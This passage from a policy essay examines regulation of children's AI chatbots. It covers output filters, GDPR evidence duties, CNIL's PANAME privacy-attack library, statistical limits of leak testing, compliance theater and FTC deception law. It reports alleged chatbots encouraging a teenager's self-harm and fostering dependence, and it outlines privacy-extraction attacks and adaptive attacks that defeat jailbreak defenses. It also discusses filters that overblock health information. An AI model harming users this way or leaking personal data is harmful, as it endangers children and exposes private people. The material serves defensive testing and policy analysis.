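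The distinction affects what a company has to fix. Garcia also objected to characters that presented themselves as real people and to a service built to keep children attached. The California Legislature's analysis of AB 1064 describes a similar case from Texas, in which a 17-year-old with autism grew isolated after he formed a strong attachment to a chatbot. His parents tried to limit his use, and the chatbot allegedly encouraged him to harm himself. A filter might have caught the alleged encouragement, but it would have found nothing to block in the months of friendly conversation that made him listen to the chatbot.

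Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide these cases. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. In its complaint, Kentucky also challenges the service's human-like design. The company's bankruptcy may reduce what Kentucky can collect, but it generally doesn't stop a state from enforcing its consumer laws.

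### Objections to heavy filtering

Critics of strict rules fear that companies will block too much. TechNet, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, said AB 1064 would threaten students' learning tools and crisis help, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the technology think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) advises lawmakers against content restrictions, time limits and age checks for everyone. Ambrose supports parental controls, targeted safeguards for conversations about suicide, and a voluntary signal to apps that a device belongs to a child.

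Older web filters provide some evidence for this concern. A 2002 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* tested products that schools and libraries used.

| Setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Health sites wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least strict | 87% | 1.4% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% |
| Strictest | 91% | 24% |

The strictest setting blocked hardly any more pornography than less strict settings, but it also blocked nearly a quarter of the health information. Modern classifiers account for context far better than those products did. But a company that faces lawsuits whenever its filter misses harmful content, and none when it refuses a question about puberty, still has a reason to choose the strictest setting.

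Supporters of regulation reply that the present harm is worse. Raine's parents said companies had released powerful companion chatbots to children with "vastly inadequate protections". Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) called the vetoed bill desperately needed. Adam's Law addresses part of the objection by allowing chatbots to give children suitable information about abuse, neglect and bullying. It has no similar provision for sexual health or eating disorders, where overblocking is just as likely.

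EFF makes a different complaint about the CHATBOT Act, that it turns protection into surveillance. Companies would have to offer parents a full record of a teenager's conversations and tools to analyse them in bulk. EFF warns that these records would attract hackers and litigants and could be exposed in family disputes. It adds that companies would check everyone's age to avoid liability, even though the bill states that it doesn't require this. The objection is strong in the case of teenagers who ask about abuse at home. Output filters have an advantage here that their critics tend to overlook, because a filter can block a dangerous answer without telling a parent or storing the conversation.

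*Model Legislation*, from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, says it is nearly impossible for parents to find and block every route to an AI companion. It proposes age checks to keep minors off these services. That would protect children from the services' design as well as their content, but it would require every adult user to prove their age.

The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* objects that Congress would write one product design into law when it could set standards for results. This argument is reasonable for harmful answers, because an authority can test what a chatbot writes and leave the method to the company. It is weaker for dependence, because there is no agreed measure of how attached a child has become to a chatbot, while a two-hour limit is easy to check.

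## What a provider must prove, and the charge of compliance theater

An authority can test what a chatbot writes, but under the GDPR the company has to produce evidence first. Article 5 requires the company to be able to demonstrate compliance, and Article 24 requires it to review its safeguards and update them where necessary. Article 32, on security, also requires a process for regularly testing how effective those safeguards are.

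After hackers published data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate, and courts must examine what those measures actually did about the risks. If a stranger gets the father's address out of the chatbot, the company can still defend itself if it can show what it tested and why it accepted the remaining risk.

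### A test plan for a filter

The CNIL expects a provider's file to include any impact assessment or the reasons for not doing one, the data protection officer's advice, the remaining risks, and attack scenarios ranging from the weakest attacker to the strongest. Those scenarios form a threat model, a description of who might try to get data past the filter and what they can do. A curious neighbor might type five questions about the father. A stalker could run a script that sends 5,000, and a fraudster could open fifty accounts to get around a query limit. Someone might also steal the model's weights, a risk that can't be assessed by testing the filter.

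The company should decide in advance what counts as a leak. If the chatbot spells out the house number in words, or gives the street in one answer and the number in the next, a tester who searches only for the exact address will record a pass.

Next, the company needs test data for which it knows the right result. It can invent several thousand people with addresses, phone numbers and illnesses, and plant their records in documents that the chatbot searches. A company that trains its own model can also plant the records as canaries in the training data of a test copy. Testers then try to extract the records and measure the filter's recall on those that appear in the model's drafts. Testers also need harmless look-alikes, such as a restaurant's phone number, to measure false positives. The homework company could do most of this without access to the model's weights.

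An average can hide a serious failure. If 95% of the planted records are in English and the filter catches all of them, while 5% are in Hindi and it catches 65% of those, overall recall is still 98%. Hsu and Berlin's detector had roughly this gap. The company should therefore report recall separately for each language, type of data and kind of name. A children's service should also test the filter on misspelled text.

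The attacks used to test a filter have to adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in text. In the original tests of most of these defenses, attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers tailored attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A privacy filter has a different job, but a company that tests one with a fixed list of old attacks could be just as badly misled.

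The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the detector, the instructions or the tools. A new model may write addresses in a format the old one never used. The company should keep attacks that once worked in the test set. It should also hide part of that set from the engineers who tune the filter, because otherwise they may raise the score without improving the filter.

Users will find failures that the testers did not think of. For each failure reported, the company should record the answer, the cause, the fix and the new test it added. The CNIL points out that this would complement the EU's AI Act, which already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release.

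### PANAME

Few small companies employ anyone who can carry out such attacks. The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteer testers, lists the obstacles: the research is scattered, much of the code needs extensive work before a business can use it, and there is no standard way to program a privacy test. The CNIL started PANAME in June 2025 to address these problems. Its partners are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the digital regulation unit PEReN and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria. They released the tool's first version on 7 December 2026, as Lausson (2026) reported in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*.

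PANAME is an open-source software library. According to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*, it covers five steps: connecting to a model, setting up the data, running the attacks, calculating the risk and producing a report. The attacks include membership inference, reconstruction of training data, and attribute inference, in which the attacker works out an unknown fact about someone in the training data. They can run through queries alone or with access to the model's internals. About thirty companies tried the library before release. Its makers warn that a model may still leak data even if the tests find no leaks.

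The library can connect to services that use the same kind of interface as OpenAI's, so a company could probably run the same attacks with its filter off and then on to measure how much protection the filter adds. But PANAME tests only for leaks of training data, not whether the company lawfully collected the girl's prompt or whether the chatbot tells her to skip meals. Some attacks also require a shadow model, a substitute that imitates the target, and a company renting someone else's model may be unable to supply one.

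A successful attack exposes real personal data to the tester. The CNIL warned its volunteers that the tests could count as processing under the GDPR, with each volunteer as the controller. It told them to work in a secure environment, restrict access and keep records of what they did. Planted records avoid most of this problem because the people in them do not exist.

### Ten thousand clean tests

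Even a careful test has a statistical limit. Suppose testers check *n* randomly chosen answers and find no leaks. If each answer has an independent probability *p* of containing a leak, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a chatbot that gives 10 million answers a day.

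| Tests without a leak | Upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks a day the test can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 50 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The real number of leaks may be much lower, or zero. But a company that has checked 10,000 answers and found no leaks can't claim on that evidence alone that its chatbot leaks fewer than 3,000 times a day. If the check finds one leak, the bound rises to about 4,700 a day.

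Planting invented records is a far more efficient way to test. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 10 million daily answers contained personal data that the filter should withhold. If the filter catches all of 10,000 planted records, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.03%, which means at most 0.3 leaks a day among those 1,000 answers instead of 3,000. This assumes that the company knows how often its model produces such data and that the planted records are as hard to detect as real ones. Privacy Filter's weaker results outside OpenAI's own benchmark suggest that the second assumption is risky.

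The calculation also requires independent tests. Ten thousand rewordings of one question provide much less information than ten thousand unrelated questions. The bound applies only to the kind of use the testers sampled, so a low rate in ordinary conversations is weak evidence that the filter will stop a stalker who looks for the one wording that works.

### How visible measures come to stand for compliance

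Producing good evidence that a filter works is expensive, even when the filter itself is cheap and looks impressive in a demonstration. Critics use the term "compliance theater" for measures that look like compliance but do little to achieve the law's purpose.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the main theory behind this criticism by studying American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left much unclear about how employers should comply. Employers responded with written policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which personnel professionals promoted as protection against lawsuits. As these became common, judges began to treat their existence as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and colleagues, examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999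 and found that this deference grew over that period. Edelman called the process legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law regulates end up shaping what it means.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied the theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws also use open-ended terms, such as "reasonable" security or privacy "by design". Lawyers, privacy officers and software vendors translate these into policies, impact assessments, training courses and audit reports. Regulators accept the documents as signs of compliance, even when the product has hardly changed.

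Facebook, for example, had to have outside assessors review its privacy program every two years under a 2012 settlement with the FTC. The accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook had learned that a researcher had passed data on its users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The assessments took place as required, but PwC's report gave no indication of this major privacy failure.

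Audits of AI systems show similar weaknesses. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The city's consumer protection agency later reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to their December 2025 report. A law that requires audits can therefore produce few of them, and an agency that checks lightly may miss noncompliance.

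*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer and colleagues, similarly argued that the attack tests AI companies run on their own models varied so much in purpose, method and reporting that treating them as a remedy for every risk came close to "security theater". Lin and colleagues pointed out that companies have a similar incentive to do superficial unlearning.

An output filter could easily become this kind of symbol. An official can ask the chatbot for a private address, watch it refuse and leave satisfied. Regulators also name filters in their guidance, so companies may be tempted to treat having one as a checklist item. The CNIL's robustness conditions partly guard against this because they require results from attack tests as well as a filter.

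### Telling theater from a real safeguard

The theory needs observable signs, since otherwise a critic could dismiss any measure as theater. For filters, an authority or a customer could look for these:

| What to check | Suggests theater | Suggests a real safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | The number of answers blocked | Recall and false positive rates by language, with the test method |
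| Choice of tests | The company's own benchmark only | Outsiders who choose their own attacks |
| Response to a failed test | The launch goes ahead unchanged | The company delays the launch or changes the product |
| Coverage | The main app | Every route to the model |
| Response to an alarm | A log entry | A planned action by a named team |
| Source data | The filter is the permanent answer | The next training run leaves the data out |

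The number of blocked answers sounds persuasive but proves little, because most of them may have been harmless.

Some of the cases already described fit the middle column. X's restrictions largely worked on Grok's public account but not in private chats. If the Raine family's allegations are right, OpenAI had alarms but no adequate response to them. OpenAI also gave Canadian regulators effectiveness figures that it had not corroborated. When it released Privacy Filter, however, it published the filter's worst test results along with its best, which a company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to do.

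No single sign is conclusive evidence of compliance theater. A small homework company, for example, may have no outside testers because it can't afford them. How a company responds to failed tests is probably the most informative sign, because it is hard to fake. If tests have never led a company to change anything, either its filter is exceptionally good or it isn't testing the filter very hard.

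### The case for imperfect measures

Defenders of filters can reply that the law often calls for only proportionate measures, as in the GDPR's security duty and the CNIL's guidance on erasure. If a company can't feasibly remove the father's address from its model, the realistic alternative to an imperfect filter is often no protection. The filter benefits the people whose data it protects even if the company installed it only to impress a regulator.

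*Privacy on the Ground* (2015) also provides evidence against the view that open-ended duties produce mostly paperwork. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed privacy officers in five countries and found that broad duties, combined with active regulators, had helped officers in the United States and Germany bring privacy into business decisions. Their American interviewees were leaders in the field, so the average company probably did worse. Edelman, too, accepted that a symbolic measure can have real effects.

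This defense is strong for data that is already in the weights, provided the company has tested its filter and leaves the father's pages out of the next model. It is much weaker for the girl's chat log, which the company can delete. It does not apply to duties such as parental consent, which the company could have met before collecting anything. Filters most easily become theater when a company cites the difficulty of deleting data from a model to excuse skipping steps it could easily have taken.

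### Claims a company can't support

A company that exaggerates what its filter does may also break consumer protection law. In the United States, the FTC can act against a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their decisions. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, points out that the FTC does not have to show that any particular person was deceived. Companies also need evidence for factual claims before making them.

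The FTC has already applied these rules to AI products, two of which were supposed to filter out danger to young people.

| Company and year | Claim | FTC's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| NGL Labs, 2024 | AI moderation filtered bullying out of its anonymous messaging app | The claim was false |
| Evolv, 2024 | AI scanners would find weapons at school entrances and ignore harmless items | They missed weapons and flagged harmless items |
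| DoNotPay, 2025 | Its "robot lawyer" could do a human lawyer's work | The company had not tested whether it could |
| Workado, 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Accuracy on general text was 53% |

NGL is the closest precedent for a children's chatbot. It agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering anonymous messaging to people under 18, in a settlement that also covered alleged COPPA violations. Evolv's scanners had the same trade-off between missed threats and false alarms as an output filter. According to the FTC, the scanners missed a knife that was used to stab a student, and when the school raised their sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%.

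Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals AI summaries of patients' records, advertised fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that such figures were probably inaccurate, and the company settled in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 random checks without a severe error to support a rate that low. To support a claim that its filter blocks 99.9% of private data, a provider would need to test it on about 3,000 planted records without a miss, and the claim would hold only for the kinds of data tested.

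The recent state suits against OpenAI also rely on deception law. A company can reduce its exposure by describing its tests and their results instead of promising that its product is safe.

### The FTC's proposal on steering

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a broader theory under which a filter could be deceptive even if it works as designed. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) starts from the premise that AI companies present their products as aiming for the best possible answer. A company that deliberately steers answers toward another goal without telling users may therefore be deceiving them. Both sitting commissioners voted to seek comments, which the FTC (2026) accepted until 31 July. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had told the agency to address state laws that require changes to AI models'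 "truthful outputs".

The statement is a proposal that the FTC does not appear to have finalized. Even a final version would not create new legal duties by itself, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). It would tell companies how the FTC intends to apply existing law.

The proposal exempts ordinary hallucinations because they result from technical limits, but this exemption doesn't cover filters, which are deliberate design choices. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) says the proposal also exempts cybersecurity measures and limits on speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect. The speech exemption should cover filters against child abuse images, but it may not cover a filter that blocks the father's address, which is often lawful to publish.

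A filter that withholds the father's address probably doesn't mislead anyone if the chatbot says that it is withholding something. The case is harder if the provider hides the blocklist by having the chatbot reply as if it had no information about him, which protects him but gives the user a false impression. A general notice that the chatbot withholds private people's contact details would solve much of this problem without identifying anyone. Under the proposal, the provider could not bury the notice in the terms of service and would have to make it more prominent the further the chatbot departs from what users expect. Parents probably expect a homework chatbot to withhold addresses and dangerous diet advice, so a short, visible notice might be enough.

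Under the proposal, a state law would not excuse undisclosed steering. The main example is Colorado's AI law, which the FTC believes could push companies to alter accurate results to avoid liability for discrimination. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC also suggests federal law may override state laws that require deceptive conduct. Adam's Law also requires companies to control what chatbots tell children, but they can obey it and disclose that they do, so a direct conflict seems unlikely.

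Critics dispute the premise that a model has a natural, accurate output that developers then distort. ZwillGen argues that accuracy results from training and other design choices, and that most questions have no single best answer. In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argue that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the government a judge of truth. They compare it to requiring a newspaper with an undisclosed viewpoint to change its editing or carry a warning label. They also say the FTC cannot override state AI laws that Congress has left in place.

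The technology policy group TechFreedom (2026) supports the distinction between steering and hallucination but objects that the idea of an implied promise goes beyond the FTC's own standard for deception. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) complains that the proposal does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. It adds that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant judging the news itself. Civil rights and consumer groups, including the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), want the FTC to withdraw the statement. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the FTC wrongly treats efforts to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy.

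These objections are strongest where people disagree about what a good answer is. They are weaker when a company tells users it never withholds information while running a secret blocklist, because that is an ordinary false claim. ZwillGen would keep to the older test of whether a company has evidence for what it claims about its system.
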